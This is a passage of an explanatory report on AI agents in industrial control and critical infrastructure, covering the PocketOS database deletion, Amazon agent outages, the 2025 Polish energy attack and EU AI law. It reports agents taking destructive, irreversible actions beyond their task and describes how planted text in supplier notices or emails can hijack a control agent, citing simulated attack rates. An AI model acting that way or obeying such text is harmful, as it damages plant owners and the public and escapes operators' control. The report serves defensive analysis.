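The Financial Times also reported a second, earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system.

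After the December incident, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems. This restores a check that human engineers already had. But reviewers may not keep up with the number of changes agents produce. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found in interviews that human review was already a bottleneck.

### When an action cannot be undone

The PocketOS and AWS incidents involved IT systems rather than physical equipment, but agents could easily obtain authority in a plant the same way. An engineer's laptop may connect to both a test controller and the live one, or store a password in an old configuration file. An agent working on the laptop could then reach equipment that has nothing to do with its task.

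The largest difference is in recovery. Railway could restore PocketOS's database because a copy existed elsewhere. A plant can keep copies of its control programs and settings, but not of the process. If an agent doubles the dose of a chemical at a water works, an operator can restore the old setting in seconds, but that doesn't remove the excess chemical from the water already in the pipes.

Whether someone can undo an action depends largely on time. It is possible if

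t₁ + t₂ < t₃

where t₁ is the time it takes to notice the mistake, t₂ the time to reverse it, and t₃ the time until the harm becomes permanent. At PocketOS, the deletion seemed to be permanent within seconds. Railway has since changed its system so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, a delay that its website already applied to the same action. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he would have had more than 47 hours to spare.

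A delay works well there because keeping a deleted volume for two more days harms nobody. But many plant commands cannot wait. If an agent correctly decides to close a valve because a pipe is leaking, a 48-hour delay would let the leak continue. The table compares the options for some typical actions.

| Action by an agent | What reversing it restores | Would a delay help? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an alarm limit or a PLC program | The old settings, if someone has kept a copy | Yes, usually, because few such edits are urgent |
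| Changes a setpoint slightly | The old target, and usually the old conditions after a while | Sometimes, if the process is slow |
| Stops a production line | Production, after a restart that may take hours or days | No, if the stop was needed for safety |
| Releases gas or doses a chemical | Nothing that has already left the equipment | Only if the release was not urgent |

A delay is therefore most useful for changes to software and settings. A plant could let an agent adjust a setpoint immediately within a narrow range, but hold any change to an alarm limit for two days while an engineer reviews it. This delay would do little harm, since plants seldom need to change an alarm limit in a hurry.

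The PocketOS deletion complicates the contrast Zheng and colleagues draw between reversible changes to source code and irreversible commands to a chemical process. Railway's ordinary tools could not restore the deleted volume, which could be recovered only because Railway had another copy. Crane did not know that the off-site backups existed, so they could not help his customers that Saturday. A plant owner therefore has to ask of each action what would restore the previous state, who could do it, and whether they have tried.

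Software can also damage the equipment it runs on. In a security test that the company Forescout described in September 2026, an AI agent made a mistake that permanently disabled an industrial controller.

A plant's safety instrumented system can stop a process regardless of what an agent has commanded, and a mechanical relief valve can open without any software. PocketOS had no comparable protection between the agent's request and the live database. In the comments that Alger collected, Gallagher imagines an agent that controls a building and locks people inside at 200 degrees. This could happen only if the heating could reach that temperature and had no fixed cut-out, and the doors had no manual release. Fixed cut-outs and manual releases are basic protections, so the scenario is far-fetched for a normal building. It would become more realistic if the agent could also change the settings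 of those protections.

Safety systems protect only against the dangers that engineers foresaw. A system may stop a reactor before it overheats but still allow an agent to ruin a batch, wear out a pump or shut down a whole site unnecessarily. A shutdown can also be dangerous if a hospital or waterworks depends on the site's electricity.

### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

On 12 February 2026, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 "misconfigured AI" would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The forecast concerns AI that controls or influences physical equipment. Gartner analyst Wam Voster said the next great infrastructure failure might come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", not from hackers or a natural disaster.

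In Gartner's example, a power grid uses a predictive model to balance generation and demand. Because the model is misconfigured, it misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and unnecessarily isolates part of the grid or cuts off customers across a region or even a country. Voster argues that such errors are hard to foresee because even developers cannot always predict how a small configuration change will affect a complex model.

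A misplaced decimal can certainly matter. In Network World, Gogia mentions smoothing, a calculation that removes random jumps from sensor readings, as one place where a small change could hide a warning. A common version is

yₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)yₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the latest reading, yₜ the smoothed value and α a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose a pressure is steady and then rises by 0.1 bar a minute, the sensor reports once a minute, and an alarm sounds when the smoothed value has risen by 1.5 bar. With α at 0.5, the alarm sounds after 16 minutes, when the true rise is 1.6 bar. If an engineer types 0.05 by mistake, it sounds after 30 minutes, when the true rise is 3.0 bar. The smoothed readings would look perfectly normal while the pressure was steady, so the mistake could go unnoticed until the day it mattered.

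That error could occur in any alarm system with a smoothing filter, with or without AI. A learned model could make the error harder to find, because the model's sensitivity may depend on thousands of values that no engineer entered. In the same article, Morris raises a related worry that AI may treat a slow drift in a valve's readings as normal variation. The agents in the Swedish timber-kiln simulation missed a fault of that kind. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 shows that a routine, authorised change can cause enormous disruption.

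The mechanism is plausible, but that is far from enough to support the forecast. Gartner says that modern grids rely on AI for real-time balancing, but names no grid on which an AI system can cut off customers by itself. It also doesn't give a probability for the forecast or say how often such events have happened so far. The commentators in Network World call a disaster likely but give no figures either.

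A rough calculation shows what the forecast implies. The G20 includes 19 individual countries, so three years give 57 country-years. If the chance of such a shutdown is p per country per year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁷

| Chance per country per year | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | about 6 per cent |
| 1.2 per cent | about 50 per cent |
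| 4 per cent | about 90 per cent |

Gartner writes that such a shutdown "will" happen. If that means 90 per cent confidence, each country would have to suffer one about every 25 years on average. That rate seems too high if the forecast refers to a whole country losing its electricity or water, because few AI systems are known to have the necessary authority. A shutdown would be much less surprising if the forecast also covers a single power station or regional water company, since there are thousands of those. Gartner does not specify in its announcement which it means, or whether "by 2028" includes that year.

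Even after a shutdown, people might disagree about whether Gartner's forecast had come true. Judging by Amazon's response to the Kiro report, the operator might blame an employee who entered the wrong setting, while Gartner could count the same event as misconfigured AI. Gartner's description begins with a well-intentioned engineer, so almost any serious error involving AI could fit it.

Gartner recommends that operators of critical infrastructure install a secure override or "kill switch", test changes on a full-scale digital twin, and monitor AI systems in real time, with a way to undo changes to them. These precautions are reasonable even if the forecast is wrong, but each has limits.

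An override helps only if someone notices the problem in time and something else can take over, as the local rules can at Google's data centres. A grid that used AI to balance supply and demand would need a conventional controller ready to do the same job as soon as someone switched the AI off. Operators would also need to know whether the switch stops only the AI or the grid as well.

A digital twin could catch many configuration errors, such as the wrong smoothing setting, if engineers tested it with rising pressure. But it would miss anything its builders did not know about. Before July 2024, for example, a twin of Virginia's grid would probably have left out the data centres' rule for counting voltage dips.

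In Network World, Bob Wilson of Info-Tech Research Group proposes a less expensive measure, which is to tightly control who may change an AI system's settings, how they test and introduce changes, and how quickly they can reverse them. A second engineer who compared the old and new values might well notice that 0.5 had become 0.05. This check would be less effective for a retrained neural network, where thousands of values change at once and none has an obvious meaning. Operators also have to reverse a change early, because if a grid model has already cut off a city, restoring the model's old settings does not reconnect anyone, and the supply still has to be brought back in stages.

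## The 2025 attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, somebody attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer in Poland. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer security incidents, compares the attacks to arson, because the attacker set out to destroy things and did not ask for money.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes no AI controller at any of the sites. The only sign of AI is in the script that destroyed files at the manufacturer. A language model probably wrote most of that script. Its method of overwriting files looks designed for speed, but overwriting them completely would have been faster. The attack is relevant here because it shows what someone can do with equipment that accepts commands over a network, the kind an AI agent needs to control industrial systems.

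### What stopped and what kept running

Each wind or solar farm connects to the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. A controller there reports to the local grid company and carries out its remote commands. The attacker disabled these controllers, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms. The farms kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on the damaged equipment.

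CERT Polska believes the attacker had enough access to also interrupt generation. According to its analysis, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. In two cases, the attacker also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. A site generating power without a working relay is less protected, though this may cause no harm until a fault occurs.

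The larger heat and power plant supplies almost half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network since March, but CERT Polska could not confirm that they also carried out the December attack. On 29 December, the attacker tried to destroy data across the plant's computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the destructive program on more than 100 machines where it was already running. A second attempt that day also failed, but the attacker overwrote some data on server disks.

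The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attacker stopped several PLCs at about 7 a.m. and locked them with a password. At about 7:30, while the attacker was still in the network, staff began resetting the PLCs and reloading their programs from backups. They kept the outage short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

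Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the staff first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. It needed more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because resetting the PLCs had erased their logs.

It is still unclear who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attacker's servers and other infrastructure overlapped with those of a group that analysts link to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

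### Ordinary weaknesses

At every affected farm, anyone on the internet could reach the remote-access system, and a password was enough to log in. Many devices inside still had their default passwords. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. A shared password acts much like a shared cause in the beta-factor model, since an attacker who obtains it can get into every farm that uses it.

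Control-screen computers at some farms escaped damage because they had different passwords and the attacker tried but failed to get in. The firewall at the smaller heat and power plant also withstood repeated attempts.

The attacker reached that plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with such sites. Each device needed to contact only the grid company, but the network's settings let any device contact any other. In a network of 200 devices, this allows 19,900 connections between pairs of devices, although the devices need only 200, one each to the grid company. CERT Polska had not seen an attack through such a network before. It found that the same settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread elsewhere. It recommends that plant owners block contact between devices and treat any private network they do not control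 as no more trustworthy than the internet.

The grid company required the wind farm to send data over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to reach the company's own systems. But it had set no requirements for the management interface of the farm's mobile router, and the attacker used that interface.

### What remote commands offer an attacker

An attacker can close a remotely controlled valve from another country, and can do the same at thirty sites on the coldest morning of the year. Closing the valves by hand would require getting into each plant in turn. In Poland, grid companies also lost the remote link, so they could not use it to respond.

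The Polish attacker mostly disabled equipment, which people noticed quickly. An attacker who left the equipment running but gave it harmful setpoints could go unnoticed for longer, but would need some understanding of the process, which AI could make easier to get. In *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents that already had network access to real industrial controllers achieved a sustained physical effect on simulated processes in 75 of 240 laboratory runs.

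Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that AI has already enlarged the attack surface of critical infrastructure, including power stations, as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports.

### What an AI agent adds

A language-model agent may read maintenance notes, supplier notices and emails as well as plant data. Anyone who can alter one of these may be able to influence the agent's actions without logging in to the control system. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated nuclear control room run by language models lost a critical safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of attack sessions, depending on the model. Sessions that succeeded against one model rarely succeeded against another.

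The main defence is to keep outside text away from the agent that can issue commands. One agent could read supplier notices and only give advice, while another controls the tank using a short list of verified measurements. A plant could also have a different model check each command, since a message that manipulates one model may not work on another.

An agent's credentials create another security risk. To coordinate a repair, an agent might need access to the control system, the maintenance database and the ordering system, so an intruder who takes over the agent gets access to all three. In Poland, the attacker had to find a route from a wind farm to a heating plant, which an agent with credentials for both would have provided.

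The defence here is to give the agent a separate credential for each task, with only the permissions that task needs, and to make it expire soon afterwards. The FBI also wants companies to stop using permanent credentials for machines, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The Polish attacker was exploring the smaller plant's network eleven days before shutting down the turbine. Credentials that expire within an hour would not necessarily keep out such an intruder, but one stolen on the first day would no longer work by the day of the shutdown.

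The plant's owner also depends on the company that supplies the agent's model and its updates. An attacker who breaks into that supplier may be able to reach all its customers. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes a compromise affecting customers of one cloud backup service, after which attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations.

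Owners can require a digital signature on every update, test it at one site first, and keep the previous version ready. The signature helps only if someone checks it. Some of the damaged controllers in Poland could verify that new software was genuine, but nobody had switched the feature on. A signature also proves only where an update came from, and a genuine update can still be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024.

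Finally, a hijacked agent's commands can look normal. A stopped PLC is obvious, but an agent that adjusts setpoints all day could make a harmful adjustment through its usual connection, with its own credentials and within its permitted range. The staff might mistake it for an AI error, much as the Polish plant first blamed a contractor. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* mentions that agents can also act faster than people can review their actions.

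Checking who sent a command doesn't help in that situation, so the plant has to monitor the command's effects. In the tank, a second level sensor that the agent can neither read nor change could raise an alarm if the forecast does not explain a change in the level. The plant should also record each command and the data behind it somewhere the agent has no permission to edit. Investigators could then tell whether the agent made a poor decision from good data or somebody had given it false data. The record also has to survive the recovery, unlike the logs on the Polish PLCs.

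### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that attackers are combining automated tools, built for companies to test their own security, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but that none of the weaknesses were new. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

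The Polish case supports that view, since unique passwords and a second login step would have removed several of the weaknesses there. But the NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about. Current tools generate a lot of activity, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Good practice is also hard to apply to old equipment. The NCSC's annual review found that many systems in the energy sector were not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

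The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations. An earlier FBI alert, from 13 November, listed energy and manufacturing among the targets of one such tool. In some incidents, according to Legal 500, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

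None of these accounts describes an AI-assisted attack that took control of physical equipment. The FBI names no victims, and its "critical infrastructure sectors" include government and law enforcement, so many of the attacks may have affected only office systems. In Poland, intruders stopped a turbine without any known help from AI agents. An attack that uses AI agents to take control of equipment is plausible, especially since the Polish attacker had already automated parts of the work, but it is still a forecast. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years.

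### Defences that work against both attacks and accidents

A separate safety instrumented system can stop a process whether the dangerous command came from a faulty model or an intruder. Separation matters even more against an intruder, who will try to make the protective layers fail together.

Suppose an attacker takes over a plant's ordinary controls once in 50 years, silences the alarm and pushes the process past its limit. If the attacker can't reach the safety system, and that system fails one time in 100, an accident follows about once in 5,000 years. If the attacker can disable the safety system over the network, an accident follows once in 50 years. The attack on protection relays in Poland shows that attackers do target protective equipment they can reach.

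Narrow permissions also work in both cases. If the tank's PLC accepts only level setpoints between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, neither a confused agent nor a hijacked one can set it to 3.6 metres. But an attacker may deliberately hold the setpoint at the worst permitted value, so the owner has to check that the plant can tolerate any permitted value for a long time, even if it is held at every site at once.

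Backups of control programs help operators recover from a mistake or an attack, as long as an intruder cannot alter them. The smaller Polish plant recovered quickly because its staff had copies of the programs and knew how to reload them.

### Defences that can conflict

A remote override is valuable when an AI system makes a mistake and nobody is on site. The NCSC's interim advice on agents includes the ability to halt them rapidly, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. But an attacker could also send a command that stops the AI at forty plants.

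How much harm that would do depends on what takes over. At Google's data centres it would be local rules, but at Yokkaichi it might be operators who are out of practice. Staff also need a local switch that works without the network. In Poland, the attacker disabled the remote equipment itself, so any override that relied on it would have failed.

Security teams want to install updates quickly, before attackers can use a known flaw, while plant engineers want to test every change first. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes them largely to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attacks. Johnson writes that such updates appear to be part of the cause.

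A plant can patch its internet-facing remote-access devices and its PLCs on different schedules. The remote-access devices need fixes within days, and updating their software rarely disturbs the process. If those devices are secure, the PLCs behind them can usually wait until the fix has been tested and the plant has a planned shutdown. An AI model is harder to update, because a new version that resists a known manipulation may also control the process differently. The owner could limit the AI to giving advice until engineers have tested the new version, if someone can still run the plant without it.

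The FBI also wants companies to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and to let staff review it afterwards. Wrongly isolating a computer in a plant could cut off the screen operators use to monitor a reactor, whereas in an office it would interrupt someone's work for an afternoon. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in operational technology the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. The NCSC recommends starting with the lowest-risk actions, often ones that only advise a person, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

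Even revoking an AI agent's credentials needs preparation. If the agent has just set a tank's target level to 2.5 metres ahead of a predicted shortage, the PLC will keep filling the tank to that level after the agent loses access. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether the PLC should hold the last setpoint, return to a default or wait for an operator, and the safest choice may differ between tanks.

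## Official guidance and law

Official guidance covers much of what plant owners have to decide about AI, such as who can override it and what takes over when it fails, but the guidance is voluntary. Binding law covers less. Its strictest duties apply to AI with a safety function, but most of the AI now controlling industrial equipment is used to save energy or increase output.

### Advice from nine agencies

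The main document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine security agencies from seven countries published together in December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fallback.

Understanding AI includes training staff to check its output against another sensor or their own senses. Considering its use starts with asking whether an established technology would do the job. In the agencies' invented example, a plant that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets its targets beforehand, including 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and few enough false alarms that operators keep responding to them. Governance means deciding who is responsible for each part of the system and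 testing the system away from live equipment first. For oversight, owners should log what the AI receives and produces, and define what counts as safe behaviour.

Most of the risks that the agencies list need no attacker.

| Risk | How it arises | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The process changes, or new data no longer resemble the training data | Monitoring and regular revalidation |
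| Poor data | Sensor data vary in quality and include few dangerous situations | Help from experienced operators in choosing data |
| Alarm errors | False alarms distract operators or stop the plant unnecessarily | Knowing how often the AI is wrong |
| Operator dependence | Staff miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills | Training and clear procedures |
| Opaque decisions | Engineers cannot tell why the AI acted, so recovery takes longer | Logs and, where possible, models that people can interpret |
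| Complexity | More automated actions depend on one another, so one failure can set off others | Simpler technology if it meets the need |

The agencies also name "safety-process bypasses" as a significant risk, but describe only those that an attacker causes. A bypass can also happen without an attacker, for example if an interlock keeps blocking an AI's commands and someone disables the interlock to keep production going.

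Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, because the faults it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a boiler develops two leaks a year and a model checks it once a day. The model detects 90 per cent of leaks and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other days. It therefore gives about seven false alarms a year and fewer than two real ones, so only one warning in five is real.

### Language models, human oversight and fallback

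The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Such models can produce plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone.

The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, but they do not define a safety decision. Changing a trip limit is clearly a safety decision, and deciding to keep a plant running can be one too. In the simulated acetone plant, the agent that held the level in a leaking drum in effect decided that the plant did not need to stop, although it never touched a safety function.

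For ordinary control, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a "human in the loop", someone who takes part in its decisions. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. This advice is hard to apply to a system like Google's, which acts 288 times a day. Engineers could instead approve a permitted range, so that the AI needs a person's approval only to go beyond it. The agencies suggest a similar approach for AI that updates control logic, where a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor could bring in a person.

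Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before they switch back, and add its possible failures to the plant's safety analysis and emergency plans. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. This suits a system that only gives advice, but a closed-loop controller needs access to the network, so its owner has to rely more on limits in the PLC.

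This guidance is voluntary, and owners do not have to report whether they follow it, whereas grid companies did have to report after NERC's 2026 alert. But owners can make parts of it binding on a supplier by contract. The agencies suggest terms that require a supplier to disclose which parts of a product contain AI, warn customers if the AI is found to give improper advice, and let operators switch it off.

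### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI to manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and make human oversight possible. In critical infrastructure, AI is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not count as high-risk under this provision.

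In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and rewrote its definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. AI that only optimises performance or automates a task does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

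An older passage in the Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, complicates this by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. That description covers a fire alarm but not a controller that runs a boiler all day, however dangerous the controller's failure would be. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the newer wording about failure should carry more weight.

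The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) offer more detail, but state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft appeared in May, before the amendment. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds a further condition: the authorities must have designated the organisation using the AI as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one heating plant but not at another.

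The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI covered | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
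| Safety components in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier that sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave a model unchanged even when drift makes retraining advisable. It also favours identical copies at many sites, which makes a common-cause failure more likely.

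### Is all AI at the Dåva plant high-risk?

Umeå Energi runs the Dåva heat and power plant in Umeå, Sweden. With Umeå University, it is developing AI that would warn operators of boiler leaks early enough to prevent unplanned shutdowns. According to etn.se, the website of Elektroniktidningen, Dåva is a safety-critical plant, so every AI system there automatically counts as high-risk.

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose and what its failure could do, not on the plant where it is used. An AI that forecasts a city's heat demand for the next day would be unlikely to qualify. *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also excludes robots that patrol heating plants and can only detect problems.

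The leak predictor is harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald lists six kinds of safety function from the draft guidelines, including detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if left unaddressed. A boiler leak might do that. However, the AI Act Service Desk excludes AI that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the AI does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently.

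Dåva's operators would make the final decisions, but human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category, as another law firm, ADVANT Nctm, notes in *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The leak predictor is probably not high-risk, though, if the boiler's ordinary protection stays in place. That could change if the plant came to depend on it, for instance by inspecting the boiler less often because the AI had found nothing.

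### Machines whose safety functions learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to replace the existing machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

On a driverless truck, for example, software that learns to recognise people and stops the truck for them performs a safety function, but software that learns to choose the quickest route does not. It is less clear whether a model is "self-evolving" if engineers train it in the factory and then freeze it. A frozen model is almost as hard to check as one that keeps learning, but a manufacturer could argue that it no longer evolves.

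Some requirements also cover self-evolving control systems that have no safety function. Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

The July 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that once it does, manufacturers should not have to assess an AI component under one law and the complete machine under the other.

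### What the functional-safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Under both, engineers first specify a precise safety function, such as closing a tank's inlet within five seconds when the level reaches 3.9 metres. They then assign the function one of four reliability grades, called safety integrity levels, according to how much it must reduce the risk.

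Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of similar valves. Software fails because of mistakes in how it was specified or written, rather than wear, so safety standards regulate how people develop it. Developers must write down each requirement, trace it through the design to the code and tests, review the work, and analyse the effects of every later change. The higher the required safety level, the stricter the methods. Plants usually build their safety logic from simple, well-tested blocks, which keeps this work manageable.

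A learned model fits this process badly. Developers train it on examples because they cannot write a complete specification, and no single number inside a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Reviewing the code that runs the network reveals little about how it will behave. Retraining can change every response, so engineers may have to repeat most of the checks. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three higher safety integrity levels.

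Testing can replace only part of this. If a function fails with probability p each time the plant needs it, the number of failure-free tests, n, that would show this with 95 per cent confidence follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 tests, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The tests must also resemble the emergencies in which the plant would need the function, and most plants have records of very few such emergencies.

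ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, proposes sorting AI technology into three classes but sets no requirements. Engineers can develop and check the first class under existing standards. The second class does not meet those standards, but additional methods can make up the difference. No known methods are sufficient for the third. The report also grades uses of AI by their influence on safety, and one grade covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers requirements, guidance and examples.

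For most plants, the simplest solution is to keep learned models out of the safety system. Koelemij argues that an autonomous system should never both optimise a process and protect it, and that it should be unable to change trip settings or shutdown logic. This separation works for a tank, where a switch can detect a high level, but is harder for a driverless truck, because no simple fixed rule can reliably distinguish a person from a rock. On such a truck, a learned model may protect people better than any conventional alternative, even though it is harder to certify.

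### An optimiser that causes more trips

An AI that saves fuel by running a boiler closer to its pressure limit can make the plant depend more on its safety system, as could happen with the distillation tower at Yokkaichi. If the boiler used to trip once in ten years and now trips once a year, accidents become ten times as frequent, even though the AI is doing what its owner wanted.

Koelemij warns that a series of small changes, each acceptable by itself, can use up a plant's safety margin. He describes this as a way to attack a plant, but ordinary optimisation can have the same effect.

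The AI Act probably does not require anyone to assess the boiler optimiser. An optimiser counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people, but this one has not failed. Its supplier could also argue that even a malfunction would endanger nobody, because the safety system would stop the boiler first. The Commission's help page uses similar reasoning to exclude the AI for gas pipelines. On that argument, the optimiser would go unassessed because the boiler has a safety system, even though the optimiser puts more demands on that system.

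A stricter reading is possible. ADVANT Nctm reports that the draft guidelines treat AI that optimises household appliances as high-risk if a malfunction could injure someone, whatever purpose the supplier states. The AI Act Service Desk also counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It excludes AI that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid because it sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that errors could affect grid stability. An AI that changes a boiler's pressure could cause harm more directly than a forecast could, so there is a stronger case for classing it as high-risk.

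Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must assess the risks of a whole machine, including its controls, before selling it. This assessment does not cover the plant where the machine is installed.

Older rules for hazardous plants address the problem more directly, though they don't mention AI. IEC 61511 requires operators to compare how often the safety system acts, or "trips", with how often its designers assumed it would. If they assumed one trip in ten years, two trips in one year would be strong evidence that something had changed, since that would happen by chance in fewer than one year in 200. But this comparison can reveal a problem only after the AI has begun to cause trips.

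The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety arrangements before any modification that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. American process-safety rules similarly require employers to consider the safety effects before they change the technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process. Western Australia's mining code recommends managing software changes in the same way.

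In a high-hazard plant, someone probably has to assess the AI's effects, although the duty doesn't come from any law on AI. How well this works depends on what the plant treats as a change. Installing the AI would surely count, but nobody may think to start a review when, months later, the optimiser settles on a pressure that is unusually high yet within its approved range. Many data centres and heating plants hold too little dangerous material for the laws on high-hazard plants to apply. The joint guidance covers them, but it concentrates on how AI can fail, not on the effects of AI that works as intended.

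An owner could cheaply address much of this by recording how close the process comes to each trip limit before and after the AI takes over. If the margin shrinks, engineers can narrow the AI's operating range or redo the safety analysis without waiting for more trips.

### Objections and replies

Companies can reasonably complain that the duties are vague. The Commission's help page counts AI as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it looks for them so that an operator can check them. One system could easily fit both descriptions, and the Commission could make its examples much clearer. The joint guidance recommends thresholds for returning to conventional control but gives no values. That is easier to defend, because no single value would suit both a timber kiln and a chemical reactor.

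Cost is another objection. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. They got a delay of 16 months for critical infrastructure and a year for regulated products. The European Union accepted that complying without finished standards could be much more expensive, but noted that companies can add AI risks to their existing risk-management systems. A plant with an up-to-date hazard analysis may therefore need little extra work, while a small heating company without one would pay more, though it arguably needs the analysis anyway.

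A more serious objection is that strict rules could keep safer control out of plants. A learned controller that makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator could reduce plant trips, and each year of delay would prolong the existing risk. The reply is that the high-risk duties mostly do not apply to such controllers, and that the functional-safety standards restrict AI much more in the safety system than in ordinary control.

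This reply is weaker for AI that protects people. A supplier that markets its leak predictor only as a way to reduce shutdowns may avoid the high-risk category, while one that also promises to protect workers probably would not. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe a protective feature as something else, or to leave it out. ADVANT Nctm notes that under the draft guidelines a general disclaimer is not enough if the supplier's marketing promotes a high-risk use. That may discourage suppliers from misdescribing a protective feature, but it gives them no reason to include one.
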